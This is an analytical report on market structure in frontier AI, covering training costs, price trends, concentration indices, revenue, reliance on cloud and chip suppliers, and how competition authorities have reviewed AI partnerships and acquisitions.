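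Competition from followers can lower prices quickly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In early 2025 DeepSeek began selling a similar model, R1, for $0.55. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's price had reflected market power more than cost. That is plausible, though DeepSeek may have accepted a low margin or a loss to win customers.

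In Du's broader data, prices of mid-range models halved about every year and a half, and those of cheap models a little faster, although individual prices vary widely around both trends. Prices of the most expensive models show no steady decline. Customers evidently still pay a lot for a model that is slightly better than the rest, as one would expect if followers compete mainly with last year's models.

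### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known evidence for cheap entry is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Nearly all of that was pre-training, which took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks.

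The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's published size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's reported figure. Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, took 30.84 million hours to train on better chips, with similar or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

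The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of one successful training run, but it would not have been enough for a newcomer to start a company like DeepSeek. DeepSeek says the sum leaves out earlier research and test runs on the design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and the cost of developing that model is not included either.

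The $2 rate also assumes that the developer can stop paying when the run ends. At that rate, keeping 2,048 chips for a full year of experiments would cost about $36 million. If DeepSeek's final run made up a tenth of its research computing, as OpenAI's did in 2024, its research computing would have cost about $56 million in total. That is only a guess, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows the proportion, but it gives a better idea of the scale than the headline figure.

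Goldstein and Salib accept that the figure omits research, but reply that the published costs of OpenAI's models omit it too. They add that DeepSeek has now done the research, so anyone could make a similar model for around $5 million. That would probably cover the computing, but the imitator would also need 14.8 trillion tokens of good training data and engineers who could keep a cluster of that size running.

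Du compares the $5.4 million cost that Epoch AI's database gives for DeepSeek's V3 with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Du attributes this 63-fold gap to DeepSeek's design, because Chinese and American developers pay about the same for each unit of computing. Similar prices rule out cheaper computing as the explanation, but they do not show that design explains the whole gap. GPT-4.5 took 115 times as many operations to train, and much of that difference reflects OpenAI's decision to train a very large model.

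Access to chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than money did. Its chief executive said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money, and that the real difficulty was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

### Last year's frontier and today's

V3 matched models that others had already released. Reaching the current frontier costs far more, and the price is still rising. Dror Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive training run to date. In *The price of the frontier*, he calculates that the cost grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which means it doubled about every year. This is slower than the threefold annual growth that Korinek and Vipra cite from an earlier study, but the leading developers now disclose so little that the database may be missing the most expensive runs. Epoch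 AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the earlier trend continued.

A company's total spending has grown much faster. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of this spending pays for serving customers, so not all of it is a cost of entry. But a newcomer competing at the frontier also needs capacity for its customers, and suppliers want commitments years ahead. Reuters puts Anthropic's future obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion.

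Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million today, the cost of a frontier run doubles every year, and the cost of repeating an old one halves every eight months. In two years, a follower could match today's model for about $63 million, while a new frontier model would cost $2 billion, about 32 times as much. These rates are rough and either could change, but they fit what has happened since 2023. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but only a few of them compete to build the most capable models.

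If a regulator defines frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute, more and more developers will cross the threshold. According to Epoch AI, the first notable model above the 10^26 operations set by California's SB 53 was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If current trends continue, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their day, but they may still be more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, than any model that existed when California wrote the law.

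### Whether AI-assisted research helps the leaders

Followers could lose their advantage if the leaders' own models start to speed up research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with a better internal model writes code and runs experiments faster, so it builds the next model sooner and pulls further ahead. They cite Google's 2024 statement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code as a sign that the loop had begun. The OECD also lists self-improving models as a risk to competition, along with the possibility that developers will offer their most capable models only to selected customers.

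Google's figure is weak evidence about who wins. It measures how much code AI writes, which may have little to do with how fast research advances, and Google's rivals were using similar tools. A developer that sells its best coding model is, in effect, also selling it to engineers at competing companies. The advantage is exclusive only if the developer keeps the model to itself or refuses to serve its rivals. Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not become harder too quickly.

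A newcomer that cannot attract enough top researchers might make up for some of the missing skill by paying for AI research assistants. But both the assistants and the experiments they propose run on chips. As assistants take over work from people, spending will probably shift from salaries to computing, and the companies with the most chips will gain the most.

If the feedback loop were already strong, the leading models should be staying ahead for longer. In the OECD's data to April 2026, the lead still changes hands every few months. But the data cover only models on sale, so they would not show a lead held by a model that a developer had kept inside the company.

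## How concentrated the field is and how that has changed

Frontier AI has many developers, but measured by revenue it looks close to a duopoly. A competition authority needs to know which measure better indicates a company's power to raise prices. A safety regulator can use the figures more simply, to estimate how many companies it would have to supervise and how quickly its list of them would go out of date.

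### Two measures of concentration

The four-firm share is the combined market share of the four largest firms. It is easy to calculate but doesn't show how that share is divided among them. It is 80% whether each firm has 20% or one has 77% and the other three have 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) avoids this problem by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

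Squaring gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. If twenty firms with 1% each make up the rest of the market in the example, the HHI is 1,620 with four equal leaders and 5,952 with one dominant firm. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about six in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

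Both measures are calculated from each organisation's share of a total, and models are the easiest thing to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* charts the twenty organisations with the most notable models in 2025. The table below shows each organisation's count as a percentage of the year's total of 95, and the square of that percentage.

| Organisations | Models each | Share each | Contribution to HHI |
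|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 20.0% | 400 |
| Google | 12 | 12.6% | 160 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 11.6% | 134 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7.4% | 54 |
| xAI | 5 | 5.3% | 28 |
| Three with 4 | 4 | 4.2% | 53 in total |
| Five with 3 | 3 | 3.2% | 50 in total |
| Two with 2 | 2 | 2.1% | 9 in total |
| Five with 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 6 in total |

The unrounded contributions add up to 893, the score a market of about eleven equal-sized firms would have. The four largest firms have a combined share of 52%. Any organisation missing from the chart would add only about one point.

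By this count, concentration has hardly changed, but the leading developers have. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft produced about 47% of notable models from 2014 to 2025. In 2025 alone, Alibaba and Anthropic replaced Meta and Microsoft in the top four, and Microsoft was not in the top twenty.

An HHI of 893, which would normally suggest a competitive market, is a poor measure of market power here because a research model that nobody pays for counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users.

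### Du's estimate of market shares

Sales would be a better basis for measuring concentration, but most developers keep them secret. Du instead estimates shares of the inference market and finds that concentration has fallen steeply.

| Date | HHI | Equal-sized firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

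Over the same three years, the four-firm share fell from about 95% to 81%, and OpenAI's share from 65% to 34%. OpenAI's decline explains the whole fall in the HHI. Its squared share dropped by 3,069 points, but growth among its rivals limited the fall in the index to 2,472. One of them, DeepSeek, went from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

The shares are the weak point, because Du had no data on how much each developer sold and used a proxy without explaining what it was. The rest of Du's data consists of list prices, launch prices and Epoch AI's records of how developers trained their models, none of which would reveal sales. The direction of the trend is easy to believe, since OpenAI had few rivals in early 2023, but the exact figures are much less reliable.

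Du describes the 2026 figure as "moderately concentrated", which fits the 2010 US merger guidelines, where the threshold for high concentration was 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800. By the newer standard, the market Du measures was highly concentrated in 2023 and still is.

The difference would matter in a merger. When two firms with shares of a and b per cent merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a firm with 13% buying one with 5% would add 130 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, the American authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, although the companies can try to prove otherwise. Under the 2010 guidelines, the authorities would have scrutinised the same merger but not presumed it harmful.

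Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that competition authorities have less reason to intervene, at least in the medium term. Even if the market shares are right, this conclusion seems too optimistic. The index fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and only 204 in the third. If that slowdown continued, the index would stay above 1,800.

### Who the new developers are

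The OECD's count of language-model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Eight developers each offer the best performance available at some price level, compared with two developers three years earlier. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

Most newcomers publish their models' weights. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. An earlier working paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) gives more detail. During 2025, the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter almost doubled, from 43 to 85. By December, 75 of them had open-weight models and ten kept their models closed, the same number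 as in April.

The total of 85 overstates the number of competitors because it includes organisations that only modify someone else's open-weight model. It is also cumulative, so it still includes developers that have given up.

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results, but they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% by August, then fell back to a quarter by December after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may pay so much more for closed models because benchmarks miss real differences in quality, or because customers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Either way, a seller that can charge ten times as much as an apparently similar rival and keep most of the customers probably has some market power.

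Price competition between companies that sell access to the same open-weight models also keeps prices low, and it has little to do with competition between developers. Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and more than 20 companies offer some of these models. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore lower prices across the market without earning much itself.

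### Usage on OpenRouter

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025. Anthropic peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google passed 40% around midyear. In December the ten most popular models accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Concentration stayed fairly stable, with the leading developer holding between 25% and 50%.

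Concentration is higher for individual tasks. The HHI for translation was close to 8,000, about the HHI of a market where one firm has 89% and a single rival has the rest. For programming, health and marketing it was between 3,000 and 5,000. Demirer and colleagues don't claim that any of these tasks is a separate market in the legal sense. A customer who translates with one general-purpose model could usually switch to another, so a high share may reflect a popular product more than a lack of alternatives.

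OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1% of all inference. Many of its customers are start-ups, and nearly half of its recent usage was for programming. Demirer and colleagues warn that the shares do not represent the global market. OpenRouter's main attraction is that it makes models easy to compare and replace, so its customers probably switch models more often than most users do.

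### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI notes that no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

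Many of the changes in which model led took place within one company. The lead in Epoch AI's scores changed six times between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Only two of those changes moved the lead to a different company. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI in November, and OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later. In most of the other changes, a new OpenAI model replaced an older one.

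The margins can also be tiny. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160 in Epoch AI's table, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. A later version of the table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The uncertainty range for each score spans more than ten points, so the two models are effectively tied.

Most of the recent changes at the top involved companies that were already there, so frequent changes are weak evidence that newcomers can reach the top.

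### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue is the best documented. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* takes these figures from the company's registration statement:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million |

The annual accounts in an American registration statement must be audited, but half-year figures need not be. The sales figures that circulate for OpenAI are unaudited and usually annualised (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve).

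Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By that estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic earn about 91% of the eight firms' AI revenue. If they earned equal amounts, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for the eight firms would be roughly 4,150, and an unequal split would make it higher.

Google is the most important omission. If its models earned as much as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the HHI would fall to about 2,900, still far above the 1,800 line. Nobody outside Google knows how much its models earn, and part of Epoch AI's comparison must rest on unaudited numbers. But it would take several more large sellers to bring the revenue-based HHI near the 893 calculated from model counts.

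Revenue depends on more than a company's rank on the capability index. Anthropic's revenue grew from millions to billions over about two years in which it never led Epoch AI's index. Programmers on OpenRouter usually chose its models for much of 2025, which seems to have helped its revenue more than first place on a general test would have.

### Exits and stalled entrants

Several well-funded start-ups have stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its three founders. Inflection then turned to adapting models for businesses. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in June 2024, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August. Character.AI then stopped training its own large models. In China, 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025.

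In the three American cases, the larger company hired people from the start-up and licensed its technology, but the start-up continued to exist. A regulator that looked only for takeovers could have missed the loss of a competitor. But Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024.

Other developers are still in business but have fallen behind the frontier or have not yet reached it. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, has the same score on Epoch AI's index as o3, OpenAI's best model at the time. By April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta was about nine points behind the leader, so a developer can reach the top quickly and fall behind within a year. Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab were still not at the frontier at the end of 2025.

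These cases make the entry figures look less impressive, since some of the start-ups best placed to challenge the leaders have withdrawn.

### Whether the leaders face a real threat

The field can have many entrants, fast turnover and concentrated revenue at the same time because a new model often replaces an older one from the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released new Sonnet models, usage shifted mainly from earlier Sonnet models, with little effect on other developers. The list of leading models can therefore change completely in a year while customers keep paying the same company. The new open-weight developers add to the number of competitors but add little to total revenue because they charge a tenth of the price.

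Customers of the leading AI companies are technically free to leave. Developers on OpenRouter can compare prices directly and switch models with little effort (Lisk, 2026). Anthropic mostly charges by usage, so customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic warns investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. Losing one or two of the top five would hurt the company, although it had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

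Whether customers do switch is less clear. Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues extended that work with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but found that more than half of firms used only one model in a typical month. The share using several had doubled in two years, from about 25% to 50%, but most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that firms were trying out alternatives without relying on them.

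The Azure data can't show that firms depend on one supplier. They end in June 2025, when nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI. A firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using several models, while a firm that used OpenAI's model on Azure and Anthropic's on Amazon's cloud would appear to use only one. The abstract of the 2026 article omits the single-model finding and mentions only OpenRouter data.

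Frontier AI can't be fully contestable, because entering the market involves such large sunk costs. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that early dominance doesn't protect a company from a determined rival. OpenAI dominated early, but Anthropic, which had $41 million in revenue in 2023, has since become one of the two largest sellers. Anthropic was already training large models by 2023, however, and the threat to today's leaders seems to come mainly from each other and from a few rich technology firms. Newcomers are a much stronger threat in the market for cheaper models.

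Price changes offer a more direct test of market power, but so far only for open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same model and found that a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more usage. That is a surprisingly weak response for an identical product, especially since OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. They couldn't run the same test on closed models because those prices rarely change. Weighted by usage, the chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9% for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. If a leading developer raised the price of an existing model, the number of customers who left would be better evidence of its market power than any of the concentration figures.

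## How developers depend on cloud and chip companies

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of frontier AI, own almost none of the chips they use. They rent computing capacity, mostly from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These suppliers also own shares in the two developers and develop their own models, which can compete for the same customers.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

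Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It takes the chip sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon and estimates who bought the chips from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures capacity in Nvidia H100 equivalents, comparing chips by the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

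The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The data also leave out chips smuggled into China, and Epoch AI can't assign a significant minority of the chips to any named company. Epoch AI counts chips that a developer rents as the cloud company's, so the 71% doesn't show who uses the capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for the five developers that probably had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025.

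| Developer | Capacity used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half is reasonable, but it depends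 on a fairly short installation delay.

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million chips, close to the first result.

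The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much capacity goes to their AI labs rather than to other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

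Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, roughly three times what its own lab, Google DeepMind, used. If the lab needs more chips, Google can move some from other work, although it has promised part of its capacity to cloud customers. OpenAI has to find a company willing to rent it more. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026.

Cloud and chip companies also depend on AI developers. Nvidia told investors that a single "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through the cloud companies that buy its chips. Epoch AI gives an illustrative calculation in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity. If they kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A cloud company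 would find it hard to threaten a customer that used that much of its capacity.

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its chips. It has since become a supplier too. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic part of its Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic now gets some of its computing power from a direct competitor with no known stake in Anthropic's success.

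### Investments that return as cloud spending

The best evidence on the terms of these partnerships comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information, under a power that doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

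By then, according to public reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement the staff call "circular spending". This is much like paying for some of the shares with cloud credit.

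Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on computing that costs the cloud company $2 billion to provide. The cloud company makes a $1 billion profit on the computing, so its $4 billion of shares cost it a net $3 billion. An investment fund would pay the full $4 billion. The discount disappears if the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to another customer, as it probably could when chips are scarce, but the deal still secures it a large customer for years.

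Cloud companies that invest in AI developers also gain some influence over them, though less than their share of the funding might suggest. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one of these three partnerships gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

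Cloud partners also receive information that other companies can't get, including developers' finances, customer usage and some details of how they build their models. The FTC points out that all three cloud companies develop their own models, so they could use this information to compete with their partners. They could also give their partners chips that other developers need. FTC staff list both as risks to watch and do not claim that either has happened. The companies had to produce internal documents, so the report is strong evidence of what the contracts contained in 2024, but it is much weaker evidence of how the contracts affected competition.

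Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part, and his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him.

### Exclusive and preferred supply

A cloud company can make a developer more dependent on it by becoming its only supplier. Until January 2025 Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI could still use it. These terms appear in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

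An exclusive supplier can hold a developer back by building data centres too slowly. It can also hurt competitors in other markets. The CMA worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which would help it sell cloud services and office software. Rival cloud companies would also lose a very large customer, and with it some of the income they need to build AI data centres.

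Microsoft's exclusivity has weakened since then. In January 2025 it became a right of first refusal on most new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, which allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026.

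Anthropic uses several suppliers, but leaving one can be hard because engineers have to adapt software to each type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, by power, at the end of 2025. About 700,000 of them were in one complex that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Moving work from Trainium to Nvidia chips takes time even if no contract forbids it. Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, which should make such a move easier for it than for a developer that has used only one kind.

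Chip companies can favour some customers without an exclusive contract. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia admitted giving priority to customers it thought would use its chips soonest. That may be a sensible way to ration scarce chips, but it also lets Nvidia decide which developers can grow. American officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment.

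### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and Google hired Character.AI's founders. Each gained an employer's control over the people it hired, but no formal control over the company they had left.

The licence in such a deal is often non-exclusive, so the start-up may license the same technology to others. This does little for competition if the people who could improve the technology have left.

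Nvidia has since used similar deals on a larger scale. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its engineers and chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts the price at $20 billion and calls the deal a purchase, whereas Reuters calls it a licence. Jolyen's *Jensen Huang's Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia's Open AI Strategy* reports that Nvidia agreed in 2026 to pay the AI coding start-up Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence. A company that pays billions for a non-exclusive licence is probably buying something besides the technology, such as goodwill, speed or less scrutiny from competition authorities.

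### Outright purchase

A buyer that takes over a whole company controls all its decisions, including whom it supplies. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code. SpaceX had announced in April that it could either buy Cursor or pay it $10 billion to work together, as reported in Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The companies released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July.

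Owning Cursor gave SpaceX a route to professional programmers, which its AI business had lacked. Cursor gained access to SpaceX's chips, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But Cursor had relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding tools of their own. SpaceX could now steer Cursor's users towards Grok, and OpenAI and Anthropic could stop supplying Cursor because it belongs to a competitor.

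Nvidia's proposed $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face raises the same problem on a wider scale. Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, and many developers depend on it to reach users. Nvidia could use the site to favour models that run best on its own chips, or to disadvantage rival chip sellers.

The US Department of Justice has reportedly asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site against rivals. The report comes from *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters story carried by NDTV that relies on two unnamed people. Such questions are routine in a large merger and may lead to nothing.

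Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face had not closed by early December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that it needs regulatory clearance and that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. The companies say Hugging Face will stay independent and won't favour Nvidia's hardware, but Nvidia could probably drop that promise later unless an authority makes it a condition of approval.

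### What counts as a merger

Merger control lets a competition authority examine a deal and block it or attach conditions if it would harm competition. The authority first has to show that the deal legally counts as a merger and that the companies are large enough for the law to apply.

British law sets a low threshold for the first test. It recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy in practice. The highest is legal control, which normally means holding a majority of the votes. An investor can therefore fall under merger control without a majority or even a board seat. Moving from one level to a higher one also counts as a merger, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

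The second test is size. The CMA can act if the target's turnover in Britain is above £100 million (£70 million until the end of 2024), or if the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service there.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how a deal can escape review under these rules. Microsoft admitted during the CMA's investigation that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA hadn't looked at the original $1 billion investment because OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain at the time. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate because it thought Microsoft's influence hadn't changed. By the time the CMA took an interest, it was too late to review the 2019 investment.

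The CMA could still act if Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had increased to de facto control. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft, and took him back four days later. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return, so the CMA began looking into the partnership that December. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, so the partnership did not qualify as a new merger.

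The CMA gave particular weight to changes the companies made in January 2025, while it was still deciding whether it could review the partnership. The CMA had worried about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing, and the changes reduced it, though they may also look like a way to escape the law. OpenAI needed more capacity anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the investigation influenced the changes. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

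### Thresholds, licences and non-voting shares

The CMA decided in September 2024 that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size test, because Anthropic's British turnover was too low and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. Even Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was below the £70 million threshold for British turnover. Two months later the CMA found that Google's investment did not give it material influence over Anthropic.

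Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a company that spends years on research before it sells much. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 400 times its revenue for all of 2023. An authority that waits until a developer's turnover is large enough may find, as the CMA did with OpenAI, that the investor gained its influence too long ago for a review. The authority can then review the investment only if the investor's control increases.

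Authorities in Britain and the European Union both considered the Inflection deal a merger, but the outcomes differed. The CMA could review the deal because it treated the team and its know-how as part of a business that had passed to Microsoft. In the EU, Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the thresholds for review by the European Commission. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway, but withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals that they had no power to review themselves.

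In the United States, the authorities can challenge a purchase of shares or assets of any size, even after the deal has closed. But they learn about most deals from notices that companies must file in advance, and the filing rules don't cover every deal. Buying non-voting shares, such as those that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, generally requires no notice. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't require notice either, because the owner keeps the right to use the technology and license it to others. An exclusive licence can require notice, as a purchase can.

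If a deal escapes merger control, regulators can still investigate it under the ordinary rules against abuse of market power. According to NDTV, the Department of Justice has examined whether Nvidia offered customers more of its AI chips if they also bought Groq processors. In such a case, the department would have to show that Nvidia broke the law, which usually takes years, while a merger review can stop a harmful combination before it forms.

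### Meta and Manus

Governments can also block deals on national security grounds, where turnover and market share may not matter. China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus after Meta had bought the company for about $2 billion in December 2025. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its parent company, founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. By the time of the sale, it had laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

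In April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta and Manus to reverse their deal. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* reports that the order came from a security review of foreign investment, and that officials had barred two of Manus's three founders from leaving China the month before.

Meta complied, and by June it had ended its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. The state-owned newspaper China Daily confirmed the outcome in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

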